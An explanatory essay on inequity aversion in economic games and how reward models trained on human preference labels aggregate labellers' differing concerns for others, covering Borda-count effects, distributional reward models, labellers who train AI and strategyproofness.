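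The beliefs people report can depend on how the question is worded. Proposers gave lower acceptance rates when asked how many people would accept an offer than when asked how many would reject it, and the researchers had to assume that the truth lay midway between the two. Beliefs may also depend on a person's own preferences. Blanco and colleagues found that people with a high α made higher ultimatum offers, perhaps because people who would reject a low offer expect others to reject it too. An economist who ignored this could mistake an offer made to avoid rejection for a generous one.

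### Options that change the choice

Whether people give in a dictator game depends on what else they are allowed to do, so giving is not simple evidence of concern for the recipient. John List, in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), compared a game in which dictators could only give or keep money with one in which they could also take a dollar from the recipient. When taking was allowed, the share of dictators who gave something fell from about 70% to about a third.

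No fixed values of α and β can explain this drop. If a dictator prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing, she should still prefer it when the experimenter adds the option to take money. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model she wouldn't take money either, because that would increase a lead she was already willing to pay to reduce. One explanation is that people want to avoid the meanest available choice. Keeping everything is the meanest choice when they can only give or keep, but it looks more respectable when they can also take.

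The Dutch experiment may show a similar effect. A quarter of dictators gave €5.50 and kept €4.50, although they could have kept €5.50 and given €4.50. The gap is a euro either way, so under Fehr and Schmidt's model only someone whose β exceeds 1 + α would choose to keep the smaller share. Very few people could meet that condition if the other estimates are roughly right. Some of these dictators probably gave the larger share out of politeness, because the researchers didn't allow the equal split they would have chosen.

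A responder's options also limit what can be inferred from her choice. In the usual ultimatum game she can only accept the offer or destroy all the money, so mild and furious objections look the same. In *What Do Bargainers' Preferences Look Like?* (2003), Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie instead let her shrink both players' payoffs by any proportion, as long as it was the same for both. They called this a convex ultimatum game because she could choose any point between full acceptance and full rejection.

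Suppose the proposer offers s out of a sum P, with s below half, and she keeps a fraction t of the money. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, her utility is

t·[s − α(P − 2s)]

She does best with t = 1 if the bracket is positive and t = 0 if it is negative. She would choose something in between only if the bracket were exactly zero. Some responders did shrink the sum partway, which suggests that their dislike of being behind is not linear, or that they wanted to punish the proposer without giving up everything themselves. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that other models of fairness might fit their data equally well, and recommend giving players more options to find out.

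### Curved aversion or curved money

The finding that each extra euro a person is behind others hurts less than the one before also depends on the assumption that utility is linear in one's own payoff. Bellemare and colleagues allowed curvature only in aversion to inequality because they expected that they could not estimate both curvatures accurately.

With a fixed sum of €10, a responder's own payoff s determines the gap g, which is 10 − 2s for offers up to half. Curvature in how she values her own money can therefore be mistaken for curvature in her penalty for being behind, and vice versa. Suppose she values her own money linearly and her penalty is g − 0.02g². For every offer up to half, she makes the same choices as someone with a linear penalty αg, where α is about 1.33, and an own-payoff utility of s + 0.133s². The two total utilities differ only by a constant factor of 0.6, which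 the noise parameter λ absorbs.

The second person values each further euro more than the one before, which seems unlikely for such small sums, so the researchers' interpretation is more plausible. This conclusion rests on an assumption about how people value money, because the responders' choices alone don't favour that interpretation. An experimenter could tell the two curves apart by varying the sum or by using lotteries with a shared prize.

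### Altruism or a dislike of inequality

Someone who gives to a person with less may want to reduce the gap, or may simply want that person to have more. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) argue in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that if a utility function has no term for altruism, the estimate of inequality aversion will include the effect of altruism.

A simple case shows how. Suppose someone's utility is her own money plus half of the other person's, and she does not care about the gap. We can rewrite her utility as

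own + 0.5·other = 1.5·[own − ⅓·(own − other)]

When she is ahead, her utility is 1.5 times Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a β of a third. An economist who saw only the choices she made when ahead would conclude that she dislikes being ahead. When she is behind, the formula needs an α of minus a third, because she is happy for the other person to get more. Fehr and Schmidt's model excludes negative values of α, so the best-fitting α would be zero, and the model would fail to predict that she would pay to help someone richer than herself.

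Stanley and colleagues tried to separate the motives by using a wider range of choices. Their 73 students repeatedly chose between two divisions of points, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5, so the total varied and a student could be ahead, behind or level. In other rounds, the students predicted what another student would choose. The researchers compared 526 utility functions by how well they fitted the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

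The best function had separate terms for a person's own payoff, the other's payoff, being behind and being ahead, and let the terms curve differently. The highest-ranked of the well-known models came 255th, and Fehr and Schmidt's came 292nd. Adding an altruism term usually improved the fit, even after the penalty, though allowing curvature improved it much more. This is evidence that the altruism term helps to describe people's choices, but comparing fits doesn't show which other terms pick up the effect of altruism when a model leaves it out.

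The estimates also reverse the usual order of α and β. The students' average penalty weight was 0.26 for being ahead and 0.02 for being behind, and 68% of them had a larger weight for being ahead. These weights can't be compared directly with the pooled α and β, because they apply to curved terms and the weight on a person's own payoff averaged 0.68 instead of 1.

There is a deeper reason for caution. If all the terms are linear, two-person choices can't separate altruism from the comparison terms, just as they can't separate a concern for the total. Consider these two people:

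| | Weight on own payoff | Weight on other's payoff | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose Ann has no altruism and dislikes being ahead more than being behind, while Ben is somewhat altruistic and dislikes being behind more. They still assign the same utility to every pair of payoffs. If they get 8 and the other person gets 2, Ann's utility is 8 − 0.3·6 = 6.2, and Ben's is 0.8·8 + 0.2·2 − 0.1·6 = 6.2. If the payoffs are swapped, both have a utility of 1.4. So in the linear case, whether we infer that someone dislikes being behind (α) more than being ahead (β) depends on how much altruism we assume.

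Stanley and colleagues can distinguish Ann from Ben only because the terms in their function curve differently, and their method recovers this curvature worst. When they simulated students with known parameters and estimated those parameters from the simulated choices, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for altruism, 0.71 for the weight on being behind and 0.60 for the weight on being ahead. It was below 0.4 for the curvature of own payoffs and of the comparison terms. They report that averages across students were more reliable than individual estimates, but that check also assumed their function was correct. A different function, built around gains and losses from the middle payoff of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the function that fitted best overall.

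Their estimate of curvature also conflicts with the Dutch one. The students' penalty for inequality grew more than proportionally with the gap, while Bellemare and colleagues found that the penalty for being behind grew less than proportionally. The settings differed in ways that could matter. The students earned course credit and knew they might meet the same person again, so they had little at stake in any one choice and some reason to build a good reputation.

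We can avoid the ambiguity between Ann and Ben by asking only how much of her own money a person would give up for the other to get a dollar more, when she is well ahead and when she is well behind. If the terms are linear, choices can identify both amounts. Ann and Ben would each pay up to about 43 cents to give a dollar to someone with less, and up to about 9 cents to stop someone with more from getting a dollar. An economist who knows these two amounts can predict all their choices between divisions of money without deciding whether the motive is altruism or a dislike of inequality.

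## What does a reward model learn from people who care about others?

An economist who runs a dictator game knows what each option pays each player. The developer of a reward model usually knows only the prompt, two answers and which answer a labeller preferred. If the labeller cares about what other people get, that concern affects the reward model's scores, along with everything else she wants from an answer.

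Suppose one labeller makes all the comparisons and her choices follow the logit model. With enough data, the difference between the reward model's scores for answers A and B approaches λ(U(A) − U(B)), where U is her choice utility. The reward model therefore estimates choice utility, which combines her own payoff with her concern for others. Ann and Ben make the same choices from different motives, so they would produce the same reward model. A developer who doesn't know the payoffs also can't estimate how much money a labeller would give up for someone else to gain a dollar.

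### Whose payoff is at stake?

How much the money games can tell us about a label depends on who gains or loses from the answer.

Sometimes the labeller has a personal stake in the choice. A chatbot user who asks how to divide a bonus with a colleague, and picks one of two replies, is in a position much like that of the dictator in a dictator game. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that companies ask users to choose between replies when they collect data for a new reward model.

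In other cases the answer matters only to other people. A paid worker may compare two replies to a stranger who asks how to divide an inheritance, and she is paid the same whichever reply she picks. Sometimes nobody's payoff is at stake, as when she compares two summaries of a news article.

Most comparisons used in ordinary language model training seem to affect nobody's payoff, though some could affect other people. The labellers are typically crowdsourced workers, who don't receive the advice they judge. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style, such as whether a reply to a nervous speaker is blunt or warm. The worker's main personal stake is her effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) warns that unmonitored workers will save effort by labelling at random, which moves the share choosing each answer towards 50–50 but doesn't favour any division of money.

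Workers also follow instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the team behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases and tended to reject applicants who agreed with its judgements less than 75% of the time. If a worker chooses the reply that recommends equal shares, she may be reporting what she thinks the researchers consider fair.

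### What carries over from the money games

Estimates of α and β are most relevant to the user who is dividing a bonus with a colleague. But even she doesn't give up any money by picking a reply, because none changes hands unless she follows the advice.

Fehr and Schmidt's model is a poor guide to how a worker judges on behalf of strangers, because it counts only the inequality between her and each of them. Suppose she has $10 and compares a reply that would give two siblings $10 each with one that would give them $16 and $4. The unequal division lowers her utility by 3α + 3β, because she would be $6 behind one sibling, which α weights, and $6 ahead of the other, which β weights. If she has $50, she is ahead of the siblings by $80 in total under either division, so the model predicts that she won't care which they get. That is hard to believe, and people in the four-player dictator games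 of 2016 did respond to inequality between others.

A worker who judges an answer for a stranger also has to guess what it is worth to him. Suppose she gives his benefit a weight of 0.5 and thinks the answer is worth 2 to him, when it is really worth 4. Her labels will look like those of someone who knows it is worth 4 and gives his benefit a weight of 0.25. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell whether she underestimates what the answer is worth to him or cares less about his benefit.

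When nobody's payoff is at stake, α and β have nothing to multiply. The worker may still prefer a reply that praises fairness, but that preference is more like a survey answer than a choice to give up some of their own payoff for fairness.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured altruism or inequity aversion in preference labels, and recent research suggests that such a measurement would be fragile. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels aren't preferences, because people often answer without holding an opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

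The way researchers ask for preferences can also affect people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short runs of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal. One run might earn more points while the other showed better decisions. Training people to judge by one of these standards brought their choices close to it, and rewording the question alone had significant effects in some settings. The vehicle's points stayed the same, as the money did when Croson stated the same offers in dollars or percentages. An α estimated from labels might likewise depend on how the question is asked.

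### A preference that no labeller holds

Labellers also differ, and a single score per answer can't represent their differences. Suppose option A gives the labeller 5 and another person 5, while option B gives the labeller 6 and the other person 12. For a labeller with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, A is worth 5 and B is worth 6 − 6α, so she prefers A if her α is above 1/6.

Suppose that 40% of labellers have an α that high, and that everyone always picks the option they prefer. B then wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model matches this share by scoring B above A by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If we read this gap as one person's utility, we would infer that they weakly prefer B and often waver, even though none of the labellers wavers.

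The same gap is compatible with very different groups:

| Labellers | How much more they value B than A | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% with α = 0, 40% with α = 1 | +1 for the 60%, −5 for the 40% | −1.40 |
| 60% with α = 0, 40% with α = 0.2 | +1 for the 60%, −0.2 for the 40% | +0.52 |
| Everyone with α ≈ 0.1, choosing with noise (λ = 1) | +0.41 for everyone | +0.41 |

*In each group, B wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 above A.*

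In the top row, A would be better for labellers on average, assuming we can compare utilities between people and should count their dislike of inequality. The reward model still scores B higher, because a label doesn't record how strongly the labeller preferred one option.

A developer could identify the people in the bottom row by asking each labeller the same question several times, because only those people would change their answers. But developers usually pool the labels without recording who made them.

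Noise can even reverse the ranking. If the people in the top row choose with λ = 1, those with an α of 1 almost never pick B, while those with an α of 0 pick it only 73% of the time. B then wins 44% of comparisons overall, and the reward model scores A higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which making the labellers' choices noisier reverses how a model trained on the labels ranks two answers, although nobody's preferences have changed.

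The next stage of training can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score/τ)

where τ sets the size of the penalty. If the original model gave A and B equally often and τ is 0.1, the odds in favour of B become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. The 40% of labellers who preferred A would see it less than 2% of the time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, discuss this amplification of majority views under the name of preference collapse.

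### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two options, the outcome is no longer a simple majority vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the outcome in this case. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. In our example, the hidden context is the labeller's α, but it could also be her income, her mood or the instructions she was following.

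They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the alternatives. Jean-Charles de Borda promoted an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any option. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, real training uses a small sample of comparisons and a less flexible model, which obscure the link to Borda count.

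We can illustrate the Borda count by adding an option C that gives each person 4 and using the labellers from the top row of the table, who again choose without noise.

| Option (labeller, other) | Value if α = 0 (60%) | Value if α = 1 (40%) | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B (6, 12) | 6 | 0 | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
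| C (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Everyone prefers A to C, so C is nobody's first choice. Yet adding C makes the Bradley–Terry fit score A about 0.31 above B. This implies that A would win 58% of comparisons between them, although 60% of labellers still prefer B.

The order also depends on how often each option appears. If the developer draws the options to compare at random, with A and B equally common, A ranks above B only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data would not help, because the developer's choice of what to compare helps determine the order.

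The Borda count uses only ranks, so it can give too little weight to people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. A customer who cared about those students might favour answers that mention the grant, but the reward model could not distinguish her concern for them from a need of her own.

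The rule can also favour options that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers, one that strongly prefers long summaries, one that strongly prefers short ones and one that slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but training on comparisons favours medium ones. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used a survey of 5,101 Americans to estimate how Republicans, Democrats and others valued each answer to a question about buying an electric car. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice.

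These problems don't always arise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks options by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. Differences in α, the aversion to being behind, don't meet this condition. Labellers with different α agree on the value of an equal division, but disagree about divisions that leave them behind, and disagree more the further behind they are. So the theorem gives no reason to expect the Borda count to rank options by average utility when labellers differ in α.

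They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. For example, the top two rows of the earlier table produce the same labels, but their averages have opposite signs. Shirali and colleagues show that the problem remains when labellers choose with noise, as long as the developer has no information about who made which choice.

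An economist can do better because she knows the payoffs and can assume a particular model of how people value them. Suppose she asks each labeller to choose between an equal division, which gives both people 5, and one that gives the labeller 6 and the other person 6 + g. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, if choices contain no noise, a labeller chooses the equal division when their α is above 1/g. The share who choose it is therefore the share with an α above 1/6 when g = 6, and above 1/2 when g = 2. By varying g, the economist can recover the whole distribution of α without knowing who made which choice. A developer could do the same for answers with known payoffs, but the payoffs are rarely known.

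### Estimating the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version of their method, called distributional preference learning, the reward model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The chance that answer a beats answer b is then

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that something other than the text affects how people judge the answer. Another version estimates the probability of each of several possible scores, so the distribution doesn't have to be bell-shaped.

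They tested both versions on a dataset in which people had compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The labels given to the reward model did not indicate which criterion people had used. In the simpler version, the text accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores when they trained the model only on the helpfulness labels and 77% when they used only the harmlessness labels. On the combined data it accounted for 53%, which showed that the method had detected the hidden difference in instructions.

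The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of these prompts. When the researchers instead scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the rate fell to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in the other, though accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly. When they scored answers by the mean, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, at 30.5% and 32.1%. So estimating the disagreement helped only when it was used to score disputed answers cautiously.

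A cautious score would favour A over B because some labellers value B at 0. It would still favour A if those labellers valued B at 4.8, even though the average labeller would then prefer B. Scoring by the bottom 1% gives the least satisfied people something close to a veto, so choosing this score is a decision about whose preferences should prevail. The method can also show that people disagree about B without showing that the other person's payoff of 12 is the reason.

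Halpern and colleagues use several reward functions instead of one, and weight them so that the total weight on functions that score an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In our two-option example, functions that score B higher would get 60% of the weight. The researchers don't claim to recover the real groups of labellers, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same pairwise results. For example, if half of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, even though B is then the favourite of half the labellers instead of none.

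Asking each labeller to rank all three answers would tell these populations apart, and Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for three-way comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Another approach is to record which labeller made each choice. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much people disagree, and *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes reward models that adapt to a hidden variable inferred for each user. Both approaches assume honest labels, but labellers may misreport their preferences to influence the trained model, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

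### Inferring concern for others from driving

Some researchers put concern for others into the model explicitly and estimate it from behaviour. Their usual measure is social value orientation, a term from psychology for how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome. We can write it as an angle φ:

U = cos φ · own + sin φ · other

A person with a social value orientation of 0° cares only about her own outcome. At 45° she weights both people's outcomes equally, and at a negative angle she wants the other person to do badly. According to *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024), Schwarting and colleagues introduced the idea to robotics in 2019 to predict how people drive.

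Suppose that a driver who lets another car merge loses one second and saves the other driver three. If only time matters, she lets him in when 3 sin φ is greater than cos φ, or when φ is above about 18°. A self-driving car that observed several such decisions could narrow down her angle and predict whether she will yield next time.

*SocialTraj* (2025) does this with inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that a driver trades off safety, efficiency and comfort, and that the probability of a path through traffic rises exponentially with its total reward, as in the logit model. The unknown parameter is the angle φ. The program starts with a range of possible values for φ and updates their probabilities as it receives more data on the driver's path.

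*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle can't separate a selfish driver, who cares a lot about herself and little about others, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. It also points out that drivers usually can't see where another car is trying to go, so they can realistically care only about things they can infer, such as the other driver's safety and comfort. A labeller faces the same difficulty when she guesses what an answer is worth to a stranger.

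A collision hurts both drivers, so a driver who brakes to avoid one may care only about herself. To estimate φ, a researcher needs situations in which the drivers' payoffs don't always rise and fall together, such as when one driver's gain is the other's loss.

The angle also can't represent inequity aversion. In our example, someone with an α of 1 prefers 5 each to 6 for herself and 12 for the other person. φ has to be below about −8° to explain that choice. A researcher would conclude that she wants others to have less, and would wrongly predict that she would pay to harm someone poorer than herself.

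### When everyone responds to everyone else

When two drivers interact, each driver's best move depends on what the other does, so researchers may want to infer both drivers' rewards together. In multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, they usually assume that the observed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. They then look for rewards that would make this true.

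Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Even with one agent, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore studies the whole set of rewards that fit, instead of picking one. It stresses that the same game can have several equilibria that can be worth different amounts to the players, a complication that does not arise with a single agent.

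Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Whoever crosses first gets 2 and the one who waits gets 1. If both wait they get nothing, and if both go they crash and get −10 each. We see one driver wait every time while the other goes. If she weights his payoff by w relative to her own, waiting is worth 1 + 2w to her and going is worth −10 − 10w. She waits for any w above about −0.92, so we learn only that she isn't extremely spiteful. She may be generous, or she may just expect him to go.

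Even if we knew both drivers' rewards, we couldn't predict who would go first at the next bridge, because there is another equilibrium in which she crosses and he waits. As in Roth and Schoumaker's bargaining experiment, the outcome depends on what people expect. To learn more about her concern for others, we would need to see what she does when she expects him to wait.

### Agents designed to dislike inequality

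Other researchers build a concern for others into artificial agents instead of inferring it from people. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties to the rewards of agents in simple video games. The agents earn rewards at different moments, so the researchers compared the agents' running totals, in which older rewards count for less.

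In one of their games, five agents collect apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. A dislike of being ahead led agents to clean more. In another, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. Here a dislike of being behind worked better, even when only one agent had it, because that agent punished the others for taking too much.

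Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. In Nunnari and Pozzi's review of human estimates, the average α is less than a tenth as large and the average β is more than six times as large. The findings are compatible because Hughes and colleagues were looking for values that made agents cooperate, not values that describe people.

Their agents could see one another's rewards, which people can't. The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) don't have this advantage. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then estimates the others' rewards by applying that predictor to what it sees them do, as if it were in their place. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this doesn't require assuming that the other agents choose well.

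In a version of the cleaning game, the most productive agents could see the true rewards and simply wanted the others to do well. They collected about 1,530 apples, but the poorest of the five got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards, including future ones, collected about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the work almost equally. Their cooperation collapsed when each agent could see only part of the map.

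The estimates are accurate only if all agents value the same things equally. Mohamed and colleagues also tested groups in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Those two ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the reward, even when agents could see the true rewards.

Self-reference can also get the direction of inequality wrong. Suppose one agent values each apple at 1 and has eaten 12, while another values each at 2 and has eaten 10. Judged by the first agent's reward function, the first agent is ahead by 2, but it is actually behind by 8. The model would then apply β where it should apply α. A labeller who assumes that strangers share her tastes can make the same mistake, and no one could tell from her label.

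## Do people choose differently when they know their choices train a machine?

Someone who knows that a machine will learn from her answer has an extra reason to choose one way or the other, because the answer may affect how the machine treats people later. Her labels may therefore not come from the same preferences as her other choices, as we have assumed so far that they do. Researchers can test whether this matters by having people play the ultimatum game and telling only some of them that their choices will train an AI.

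### Rejecting offers to teach an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this online and analysed the choices of 213 people. Each person responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other participants. The experimenters told 110 people that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. In every round, a picture of a webcam and a line of text reminded them of this. The other 103, the control group, heard nothing about training.

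People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, which the researchers classed as unfair, than the control group did. The two groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 about equally often. The effect of training differed significantly between unfair and fair offers (F = 8.97, p = 0.003).

A selfish player might also have done this. Participants got a bonus of 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, and the experimenters promised 15% in the follow-up. Rejecting every unfair offer would cost a player about 5 cents on average. If the follow-up also paid for one round, she would get that back as long as the AI had learned to offer her 33 cents more.

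Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with about 335 people, adding a group who knew that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, about as many as people who expected to meet the AI themselves. People in the added group could not gain from their own AI, though Treiman and colleagues point out that these participants may have hoped others would return the favour.

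In this experiment, both training groups also accepted fewer of the supposedly fair offers, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4. These rejections are less surprising given that a responder who accepts $4 still gets $2 less than the proposer.

In both experiments, people rejected offers from the AI about as often as offers from other participants. Most earlier studies found that people accept more unfair offers from a computer than from a person. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their human proposers, who appeared only as outlines on a screen, may not have provoked the usual anger. Whatever the reason, a dislike of having less than another person can't easily explain why someone would reject $2 from a machine.

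*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again rejected unfair offers more often when they knew their responses would train an AI, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers then invited participants to play again, this time without training an AI, and those who had trained one before continued to behave differently. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Participants could also have wanted to be consistent, or their sense of what was fair could have changed. But someone who had rejected offers only to influence the AI would have had no reason to continue.

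In these experiments, people might reject a low offer out of either selfishness or fairness, because a rejection may teach the AI to offer more. In the three experiments of *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers, including offers they would make themselves in a later session. A selfish participant should then accept every offer, because she would earn more now and could later offer $1 to an AI that had learned to accept it.

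Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that participants relied on intuition and social norms rather than deliberately maximising their rewards. That is probably true of many, but a participant could have thought carefully and decided she wanted an AI that refuses unfair offers.

### Distorted choices or preferences about machines?

A responder's choices while training an AI would mislead an economist who used them to estimate α, the responder's aversion to being behind. The earlier responder accepts $3 out of $10 but rejects $2, so her α is between about 0.33 and 0.75. If she rejects $3 and accepts $4 while training an AI, her α seems to be between 0.75 and 2.

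Her α may not have changed at all. Suppose that influencing the AI makes a rejection worth an extra v to her, in the game's dollars. She then accepts an offer of s out of $10 when

s − α(10 − 2s) ≥ v, which means s ≥ (10α + v)/(1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the smallest offer she accepts is $2.50 if v is 0 and $3.50 if v is 2. In the 2023 experiments, a player who earned $2 in a round had a 1 in 24 chance of getting 10 cents for it, so $2 was worth less than half a cent on average. Even a very weak wish to improve the AI could therefore have changed people's choices.

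Testing at higher stakes would help separate the two explanations. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a higher α would have the same effect at any stakes, whereas a fixed wish to influence the AI would matter less as the money increased. Treiman and colleagues recommend testing larger rewards, but note that people generally accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. To account for this, researchers would need to compare people who train an AI with a control group at both high and low stakes.

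In the 2023 data, people who were training an AI were also more sensitive to the size of the offer. This fits a higher α better than a fixed v, which would reduce the logit index by the same amount at every offer. But v could also be larger for low offers, because those are the ones people most want the AI to stop making.

We can interpret the extra rejections in two ways. The first is that training distorts people's ordinary preferences, which the control group shows more accurately. Treiman and colleagues lean towards this view in their 2024 paper, which describes the result as a problem for algorithms meant to learn unbiased representations of human preferences. The second is that people have real preferences about how machines should treat people, which affect their choices only when a machine is learning from those choices. On this view, rejecting $3 in an ordinary game and rejecting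 $3 while training an AI are different options, just as Erna's last apple was a different option from an apple in a full basket.

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future. Only the people training an AI saw the webcam picture, which may also have made them feel watched, so the 2023 experiments can't separate concern for the AI's behaviour from concern for one's own image. The participants also didn't know how the AI would learn from them. Someone who thought it would copy her sense of fairness might choose differently from someone who thought it would try to keep as much money as it could.

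Which interpretation is right matters less than what the developer wants the AI to do. Suppose that an AI proposer learns how often people accept each offer and then makes the offer that earns it the most on average. These acceptance rates are invented:

| Offer out of $10 | Ordinary acceptance rate | AI's average earnings | Acceptance rate while training the AI | AI's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
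| $3 | 85% | $5.95 | 60% | $4.20 |
| $4 | 95% | $5.70 | 90% | $5.40 |

An AI that learned from ordinary choices would offer $3, while one that learned from people who knew they were training it would offer $4. The $4 offer earns 25 cents less per game from ordinary responders, so it is a mistake if the developer wants the AI to earn as much as possible from them. But it may be the better offer if the developer wants the AI to treat people as they think a machine should.

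Developers who want to observe ordinary choices may have to tell people that their choices will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and get people's consent. Disclosure may change how people behave. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse, so their choices might not represent everyone else's even if they behaved normally.

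### Labellers who misreport on purpose

The participants who trained an AI knew nothing about anyone else's answers, but a labeller with some information about others' answers may be able to get a result she prefers by misreporting her own.

In the earlier example with three options, 60% of labellers rank them B, A, C and the other 40% rank them A, C, B. If everyone labels honestly, A comes first because it wins an average of 70% of its comparisons, while B wins 60%.

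Now suppose that some of the people who prefer B falsely say they also prefer C to A. This lowers A's average without raising C's enough for C to win. If more than a fifth of all labellers do this, A's average falls below 60% and B comes first. If everyone who prefers B does it, A's average falls to 40%, below even C's, although nobody really prefers C to A.

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from labellers with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and gets her way by claiming to care a lot about a feature that no labeller, including her, cares about.

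Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, the average welfare under any strategyproof method can be as low as 1/k of the best achievable (a tenth with ten labellers), however much data is collected. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. They say it implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose from the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly when everyone else wants the opposite of what that voter wants, and the second does badly when both options are nearly worthless to everyone.

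These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method based on medians can do much better under extra assumptions. Suppose five labellers want a chatbot to recommend giving a colleague 10%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 50% of a bonus. The mean is 35%, but the labeller who wants 50% can raise it to 45% by claiming to want 100%. The median is 40%, and she can't change it by exaggerating. Claiming to want less than 40% would move the median further from what she wants.

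Their method estimates each labeller's reward function separately, takes the median weight for each feature of the answers, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. It requires that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others and that developers record who made each label.

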